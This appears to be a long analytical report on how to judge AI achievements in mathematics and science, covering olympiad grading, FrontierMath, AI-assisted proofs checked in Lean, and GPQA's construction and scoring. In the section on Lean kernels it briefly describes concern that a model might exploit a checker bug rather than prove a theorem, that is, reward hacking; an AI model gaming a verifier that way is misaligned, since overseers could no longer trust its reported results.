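According to vEnhance, IMO coordinators write a detailed marking scheme before they see any student's work. They and the leaders of each national team then read the proofs separately and meet to agree on a score. Before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that comparing AI systems fairly with students would require these schemes, which are not public. Myers advised AI developers to arrange for coordinators to mark the AI proofs after finishing the students'.

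Google said that coordinators had graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. But a volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of graders is very different from going through the official process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by another grader, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot.

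Neither grader names the companies, so their accounts do not show that Google's proofs got only this kind of check. GDN Online reported that IMO judges had certified the results of Google and other cooperating companies. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, also publicly confirmed Google's score. At the end of its own announcement, Google stated more narrowly that the IMO had confirmed the answers were complete and correct but had not validated the system or the process behind them.

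All ten proofs are very likely correct. Both companies published them, and Epoch AI's review found no gaps. Marking schemes matter most for incomplete solutions, since a complete proof should get seven points under nearly any scheme. OpenAI's exact score is slightly less certain, because its proofs are in an odd, clipped style and its graders did not have the official schemes. vEnhance calls the scheme for problem 3 harsh, and a score of 35 left no room for even a small deduction. It is therefore safer to describe the result as five correct proofs than as a gold medal.

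The companies also disagreed about when to announce. OpenAI published on 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony. GDN Online reported that the IMO had asked cooperating companies to wait until 28 July but then let them publish on 21 July, when Google did. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony. He also said that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language.

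The graders' complaint was mostly about courtesy, since the news took attention away from the students within about an hour after they received their medals. OpenAI had also made no public commitment to report a result, which matters more for judging the evidence. A student's score is still published if it is zero on a problem, but a company that tests its model privately can stay silent if the model does badly, so successes are more likely to become public than failures.

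### What the time limit leaves out

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, listed ways to make the olympiad easier for a team that still writes its own proofs. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a commentary from the same week, reproduces the list. The team leader could give students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, suggest promising approaches, let all six students work together, or submit only the best of their six solutions. Tao thought that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes.

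Several of these have counterparts in AI. A time limit restricts a person's thinking fairly well, but a company can run many copies of a model at once and fit months of reasoning into an afternoon. Google's "parallel thinking" resembles a team that shares ideas and then hands in one solution. OpenAI's researchers said they had increased their model's reasoning time from minutes to hours, with surprisingly large gains, but they did not give the cost. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing power was used, whether humans were involved or whether the results could be reproduced, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

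*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* replies that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of this help, so the missing details matter mainly for comparing one AI system with another. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the result was a trick, but the details also matter for predicting what ordinary users could do. If a proof took an enormous amount of computing power, the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could get from a model that year. Bengio and colleagues write that the models worked under "competition-like conditions", which is accurate for the time limit and the ban on tools, but computing power had no equivalent limit.

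### Publicly available models on the same problems

*MathArena* (2025) independently tests models on new competitions soon after the problems come out, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Gadgil (2025) reports in *AI for Mathematics* that the project judged the public models of July 2025 "Not Even Bronze". The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 of 42 points, while Google's unreleased model scored 83%.

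MathArena had already given the models considerable help by having each model write 32 proofs for every graded answer and then judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. It collected four such answers per problem. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, where the remaining errors were fairly minor. No public model solved problem 1, the easiest for people. On that problem, which is about lines in a plane, the two experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence.

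Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much better results from the same public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system has a model write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it. Gemini solved the first five problems this way. They did the same with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out after the olympiad, so it is the only one of the three whose training data could have included the problems.

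A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* recalled that, in an early version of the work, the researchers had told the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, so a run with hints like these is weaker evidence than one without them.

The gap between 13 points and 35 shows how much the surrounding system can matter. MathArena's test is the better guide to what a user could have got from a public model in July 2025, though it still overstates what most would have got, because few would ask for 32 proofs and run a tournament. Huang and Yang show that people who knew how to use the model could get far more from it. Bengio and colleagues cite Huang and Yang's preprint for the gold-medal finding, but it supports a different claim from the one about Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models.

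### Proofs that a computer can check

Some systems avoid the grading problem by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program verifies every step. Google's AlphaProof did this in 2024. Together with a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Extra time and rewritten questions are both on Tao's list.

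In 2025 the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as Google and OpenAI, using a model that also writes formal proofs. A formal proof leaves almost nothing to dispute once people agree that the formal statement matches the original problem. Getting that statement right can take work, particularly in geometry, where Lean's library lacked some definitions. Lean's proof checker can also reject a bad attempt before anybody sees it, and contestants have no such tool. The natural-language results were more impressive because those models had to produce complete proofs without that feedback.

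### Perfect scores in 2026

AI systems got full marks at the next olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu). The model was the lightest of three in its family and still in beta testing, and RedNote promised to release it openly. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reported that Huawei had also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

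The procedure was also clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote said the rules banned human intervention and that IMO organisers graded the solutions. This addresses much of the dispute over grading, though the amount of computing power used remained undisclosed.

The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) records a gold threshold of 29, six points lower than the year before. But a perfect score was probably a better test than in 2025. All six members of the UK team got full marks on problems 1 and 4. One student also got full marks on problems 3 and 6, while the other five got 0 or 1 on each. One team is a small sample, but the 2026 exam seems to have had at least two hard problems that strong contestants could solve, the kind Epoch AI had found missing.

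Models outside the official process did just as well. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that each scored 42 points. GMA News gives no details of how Das graded the proofs.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a larger test of eight models, including some small and cheap ones. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 mark the proofs without knowing which model had written them. After a first round, its staff also fixed faults in the test software so that technical failures wouldn't lower a model's score. AI graders may miss a subtle gap, so exact scores from this test are less reliable than scores from IMO coordinators. Still, the 12-cent price is a striking change from 2025, when neither company would say what its gold medal had cost. Now that several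 systems get full marks, the olympiad can no longer be used to rank them by mathematical ability, though it is still a useful test of how cheaply a model can do this kind of mathematics.

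## Judging ability at research mathematics

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution a strong student can find in a few hours, but research mathematicians have no such guarantee and often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve maths and science problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". AI has since solved such problems in mathematics. Between July and November 2026, AI systems and the mathematicians working with them settled several of the field's most famous open questions, including the Riemann hypothesis.

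### FrontierMath and its tiers

When Bengio and colleagues wrote the report, the best-known test of harder mathematics was FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. Professional mathematicians write its problems and other mathematicians review them. Each problem has one definite answer, often a very large number, so a program can mark it. The writers aim to keep a model's chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics below 1%. Models can run code while they work. Epoch AI has published a few sample problems and keeps the rest private, which reduces the risk of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data.

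OpenAI paid for the original set of problems, and Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that the company had access to most of the problems and solutions, including many that are private. Epoch AI withheld some for its own tests, and OpenAI agreed not to train on the rest. Outsiders can't check that promise, so OpenAI's scores deserve a little more caution than those of its competitors.

Bengio and colleagues describe FrontierMath as having three tiers of difficulty. That matches the original set of about 300 problems, which runs from advanced undergraduate level to problems that can take a specialist days. But Epoch AI added a fourth tier of about 50 research-level problems in July 2025, seven months before the report came out. The report's two scores, under 2% for the best models at the benchmark's release and about 25% for GPT-5, therefore leave out the hardest problems. The best score on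 Tier 4 was about 5% when that tier launched.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, solving the last problem in it that no AI had solved before. henry (2026) reported the result in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%, presumably the same result rounded. The tier is small, so 97.6% probably means the model missed one problem out of 41 or 42. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them.

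Even a perfect score on FrontierMath would not have shown whether a model can produce novel insights, because somebody already knew how to solve every problem. The grading program also checks only the final answer, so a model can succeed by computing small cases and spotting a pattern, without proving that the pattern continues. Open problems are a better test because they have no known solution for a model to have memorised.

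### From small improvements to famous problems

The evidence available in late 2025 supported the report's cautious wording. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have found any one of these improvements with a few months' work.

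AI's results in mathematics were much more significant in summer 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first one. A counterexample is hard to find but easy to check. A computer calculates the determinant, and two different inputs with the same output show that nothing can undo the map. The disproof was still the kind of result that Patel had conceded AI's progress in mathematics leans towards.

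The Navier–Stokes problem needed a long proof. The equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can *blow up*, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

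On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen under such a force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations break down in a specially constructed situation, and engineers can go on using them for aircraft and pipes. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* concludes that the equations are "fatally flawed", which is too strong for most purposes.

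The agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with outside forces, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University credits them with the basic idea of the programme. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used that idea, with AI's help, to prove blow-up for several related equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it hard to say how much of the insight came from OpenAI's system.

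Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on 20 November, a proof of blow-up with no outside force. With a force, a mathematician can design a push that drives the fluid towards infinite speed, but here the fluid's speed has to grow without limit on its own. Zero force counts as a smooth force, so this theorem also answers the prize question. According to a November post by Terence Tao, the work was heavily AI-assisted.

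### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. The hypothesis, as stated in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some trivial cases. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that size is no more than about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar guarantee for every larger number, far beyond what any computer could count.

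Claude had failed at the problem a few months earlier. Anthropic reported that in that attempt, an unreleased research version of the model had instead improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

The later proof came from closer collaboration. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement at length. Its timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right full-scale setting in which to try this. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

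One of Claude's contributions can be explained in outline. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for *function fields*, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof indirectly limits the number of solutions an equation can have. Suppose there are N solutions, and a mathematician can build a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution, with each zero repeated m times. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so mN ≤ D and N is at most D/m. For the same D, a larger m gives a tighter limit on N.

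This trick has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because detecting a repeated zero requires differentiation and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which would be a million steps when X is one trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

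This is good evidence of insight on Claude's part, though it depends on one person's memory of a conversation, and that person works for the company that makes Claude. It also shows how much Alpöge did. Claude needed a number theorist to choose the setting, which is different from being able to start with only the question.

### What a computer check can settle

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used for the olympiad. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the proof.

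After Lean has checked a proof, people still have to check a few things around it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains the four questions to ask in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for the new proof.

| Question | What could go wrong | The Riemann proof |
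|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in words? | A slip in a definition changes the meaning | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | It contains errors, or is too large for others to run | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | It proves something different or weaker | Two independent tools confirmed the match |
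| Is the proof free of tricks that exploit a bug in Lean? | The kernel accepts a false step | Several independent checkers accepted the proof |

A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. It still compiles because Lean rejects invalid proofs but not false statements.

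The problem gets harder when the theorem takes a lot of code to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. AI wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions needed to state it, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anybody who claims to have checked them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much safer case because its statement was in the library before anyone had a proof.

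Bugs in the kernel became a serious concern during 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean's developers had to publish two reports on such bugs in August. People then worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be reward hacking. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

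Breitner had supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, together with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel verified the proof about con-leche, and checkers that other people had built also accepted the Riemann proof. So although Claude wrote con-leche and helped write the Riemann proof, an error would have to get past all of these checkers.

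Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). These checks give stronger assurance than ordinary peer review. By contrast, after Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis came out on the day of Alpöge's announcement, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Masullo says it is far from ready.

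### What the check leaves open

Nobody yet understands Alpöge and Claude's whole argument. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide, which derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. The guide reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check. The shorter proof is probably easier to study, though it is still code.

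Lean also doesn't check what people say about a proof. Alpöge said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. The joke doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows why claims about cost, prompts and who had which idea need their own evidence.

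Credit is harder to settle, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. It can show that someone had a complete argument by a certain date. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that in the Navier–Stokes papers, mathematicians were using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. A time stamp helps show who finished first, but that was never the main point of the dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI.

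### Why a success rate needs a denominator

Famous solved problems show what AI can do, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI provided unusually good evidence of the success rate when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts can outnumber the problems they address, because several could concern the same problem. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine, as Torres summarises it, counted 377 results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By either count, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, or fewer if progress without a full solution doesn't count.

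The numerator also needs care. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the remaining results may well be right. But a strict count of only the roughly 252 theorems whose main statement appears in Lean would give a rate nearer 6%, assuming one theorem per problem.

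OpenAI's 9% success rate on open research problems, mostly from one prompt, is still remarkable. But such percentages mean little unless we know which problems they cover. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 34% of its 67 problems, almost four times OpenAI's rate, but those improvements were small and the team had picked problems that suited the system.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released a full list of the famous problems its models tried and failed to solve, so outsiders can't calculate the models' success rate on these problems. Anthropic did publish its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt had produced something else worth announcing.

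Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an Epoch AI benchmark whose set of problems is fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 significant ones, all open as of August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. This avoids most of the weaknesses of the original FrontierMath, because no answers exist to leak, a lucky guess earns no credit, and a company cannot leave out failures unnoticed or spend without limit.

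### Whether the insight was new

Companies choose which problems to announce, so a sceptic could argue that they pick ones that happen to be easy for AI. That suspicion was reasonable for the Jacobian conjecture but is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, says that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of advanced AI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus also did not expect a proof until about 2035.

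The part of the report's limit that concerns heavy compositional reasoning is easier to judge. According to Torres's summary of his comments to Quanta Magazine, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Even the shortened proof has tens of thousands of lines that depend on one another. The theoretical limits on transformers that the 2024 interim report mentioned did not prevent this, perhaps because models can write out intermediate results and build on them.

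"Novel insight" is vaguer, and a critic could always say that an idea recombines older ones. Alpöge describes the new argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. But mathematicians have usually built on older ideas, so a standard that excluded the Riemann proof would also exclude much of the best human mathematics. Human guidance is a better reason for caution about generalizing from the result. An expert directed the work on the Riemann proof throughout, while OpenAI's October results needed little guidance but were mostly on less famous problems.

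It is unclear what another mathematician could achieve with the same tools. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps better than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage does not know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, but writes that it is surely some of both.

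## Judging the claim that AI exceeds PhD-level experts in science

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing a claim about a protein or a new material usually takes an experiment. Bengio and colleagues' main evidence about AI in science did not require experiments, because it comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test made up of multiple-choice questions whose answers experts already know. Most published scores are for a 198-question subset called GPQA Diamond.

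### How GPQA's builders wrote and checked the questions

GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). "Google-proof" means that a capable person from outside the field can rarely find the answer by searching the web. One of the benchmark's builders described how the team made it in a post on an NYU (New York University) website:

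1. An expert wrote a question, which took about 30 minutes.
2. Another expert in the same field spent about 15 minutes answering it and commented on any problems. The writer could then revise the question once.
3. A second expert validator answered it.
4. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because the team paid large bonuses for correct answers.

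The expert validators had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one. The whole benchmark cost about $120,000, not counting the builder's salary, and pay averaged almost $100 an hour. Recruiting was hard even at that rate, because most top experts have good jobs and don't need extra income. "PhD-level experts" therefore means people with the right training who were willing to answer test questions, and probably few of them were leaders in their fields.

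The expert validators chose the intended answer 65% of the time, and the non-experts 34%. Random guessing would give 25%, so web access helped the non-experts very little.

The 65% covers every question the team collected, before it filtered any out. In about a quarter of the cases where validators disagreed with the writer, they acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Adding a quarter of the remaining 35% to the 65% gives 74%, the builders' estimate of how often experts agree on the answer. The builder's post describes the increase as a correction for the validators' own errors, though some accounts, including *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, attribute it to the removal of flawed questions.

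Diamond contains questions that both expert validators answered correctly, and some that one answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake. A question was included only if most of the non-experts got it wrong.

### What PhD-level experts score on Diamond

Because of this selection, the 65% is not a score for Diamond, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* presents it as one. The original validators' results on Diamond would not be a fair baseline either, because the team chose the questions partly because these validators had answered them correctly. A fair comparison needs experts who had no part in the selection.

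OpenAI ran such a test in 2024 by recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 was the first model to beat them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress, and o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question. OpenAI's announcement omits how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could look things up, so this baseline is less well documented than the original one.

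o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI gave no expert scores by subject, but if the experts did about equally well in all three, o1 beat them only in physics. The overall and subject scores together imply that biology makes up only about a tenth of Diamond, or roughly 20 questions, so a claim that a model has passed experts in "science" on this test is mostly about physics and chemistry. With so few biology questions, a biology score has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

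PhD holders missed three in ten questions on which earlier experts had agreed. This is probably because even two experts in the same subfield can know different things, an explanation given in the builder's post. A model is tested on questions from many specialties and compared with individuals who each know a few of them well. At least one of the original validators answered each Diamond question correctly, so a panel that sent every question to the right specialist would probably score far above 70%. The comparison shows that models do better than a typical individual expert, which is a lower bar than beating the best available expert on each question.

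### Tracing the report's three phrasings

The "over 80%" figure comes from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 86.4%. Bengio and colleagues cite nothing for their weaker wording, "as well as subject-matter experts". They cite only the 2023 GPQA paper for the stronger wording, "exceed", and that paper predates OpenAI's test of new experts. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report extended the claim to "science benchmarks" in the plural.

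The strongest wording is nonetheless correct for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test itself and got 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 15 points above OpenAI's experts. A second test also gives the claim some support. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* describes an earlier study in which models beat human chemists in every topic of the ChemBench test. The study also found that the models could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge their own performance.

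*FrontierScience* (2026), a paper about a newer benchmark, cites the 2023 GPQA paper for an expert score of 70%. That citation is doubtful because GPQA's builders reported 65% and 74%. The 70% probably comes from OpenAI's 2024 test, which produced a much closer figure.

### Correcting for guesses and sampling error

Suppose a person knows the answers to 60 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40 at random. About 10 of the guesses will be right, for a score of 70%. If *s* is the score and *k* is the share the person knows, then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. With this correction, a score of 70% becomes 60%, and 90% becomes about 87%. The gap between the two widens from 20 points to 27 because guessing adds more to the lower score.

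| Who answered | Questions | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full set | 34% | 12% |
| Expert validators | Full set | 65% | 53% |
| OpenAI's PhD experts, 2024 | Diamond | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| o1, 2024 | Diamond | 77.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 (Google's figure) | Diamond | 86.4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Diamond | 96.3% | 95% |

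The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely true of experts. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly when they don't know the answer. In that case the formula becomes 2*s* − 1, which reduces a score of 70% to 40% and a score of 90% to 80%. The corrected figures show how much guessing could matter, but they don't measure knowledge precisely.

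Diamond has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and a different set of questions could have produced a slightly different score. The usual estimate of the standard error from this sampling is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/198), where *p* is the share answered correctly. It is 2.1 points at a score of 90%, 2.8 at 80% and 3.3 at 70%. The true figure is likely to lie within about two standard errors of the score, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true figure of roughly 86% to 94%.

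The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the PhD experts is about four times the combined standard error, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. But the calculation cannot account for how OpenAI chose its experts, and a different group might have scored several points higher or lower.

Sampling error also limits how well reruns can check companies' own figures. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own results and found no statistically significant difference for any model. The published scores were higher for six, but on average by less than a point. This is good evidence against large exaggerations. But the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison would probably not have detected an increase of a point or two from a company picking its best run.

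### Faulty questions, elimination and leaked answers

Some GPQA questions are wrong or badly worded. After a critic on Twitter pointed out a faulty physics question, the builder replied in the NYU post that there were surely more. Requiring experts to agree filters out many mistakes, but a validator can choose the intended answer for a bad reason. The builder estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guessed that the true share is near the top of that range.

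A later check supports this guess. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts reviewed all 198 Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question's writer. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. If the official answers to all seven were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%.

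Artificial Analysis measured almost exactly that score, 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. The match shows that there is hardly any room left for real improvement, though it doesn't prove that Astra missed those seven questions. As the builder points out, once a model reaches the score that sound questions allow, it gains further points mainly by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. At its highest computing setting, Astra scored slightly lower, at 96.1%. The difference is less than half a question, which is possible only because the score averages several runs.

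The faulty physics question also illustrates solving by elimination. It concerns Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state, and it contains incorrect wording and an error in a formula. One expert validator remarked that a person could find the answer without a full calculation by checking which options satisfied certain general conditions, such as completeness, which ensures that the probabilities add up to one. A physicist who later contacted the team could also tell which answer was intended despite the mistakes. Ruling out impossible answers is a scientific skill, but researchers don't usually start with four possible answers and a guarantee that one is correct.

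Contamination is harder to rule out. GPQA came out in November 2023, so its questions could have entered the training data of any later model. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track nor disclose such overlap. Epoch AI's reruns don't rule it out, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them whoever runs the test. Astra's 89% on Diamond without visible reasoning could reflect broad knowledge, memorised answers or both.

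High scores on new questions suggest that memorisation is not the main reason models do well. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77% of a new set of olympiad-style science questions that were not multiple-choice, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 76%. OpenAI built the set and removed some questions that its own models could solve, which probably lowered its models' scores.

GPQA is no longer useful for ranking the best systems. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows the top three models between 94.70% and 95.45% on 1 September 2026, a difference of one or two questions, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of a kind of test that no longer works, with tasks that use only text, are easy to grade and take experts several hours at most. It recommends giving up at least one of these features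 or setting problems that human experts can't solve either.

### Harder science tests

Humanity's Last Exam kept the old format but made the questions harder. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and the best models had reached about 26% by October 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, presented the exam in *Nature*.

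Difficult questions are also difficult to check. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that the exam had over 1,000 expert contributors and $500,000 in prizes. Yet researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that works on AI for biology, found that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. If they are right, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 70% on those questions. The errors don't change the overall picture when the score is as low as 26%, but they would make a high score in chemistry or biology hard to interpret.

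FrontierScience, the source of the olympiad-style questions, also tries to measure something closer to research. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes its two parts:

| | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 100 | 60 |
| Written by | 42 former international medallists or national team coaches | 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers, professors and other experts |
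| Form of the answer | A number, an expression or a short text | An open-ended solution |
| Marking | Match with the reference answer | A 10-point list of criteria; 7 points count as success |
| GPT-5.2's score | 77% | 25% |

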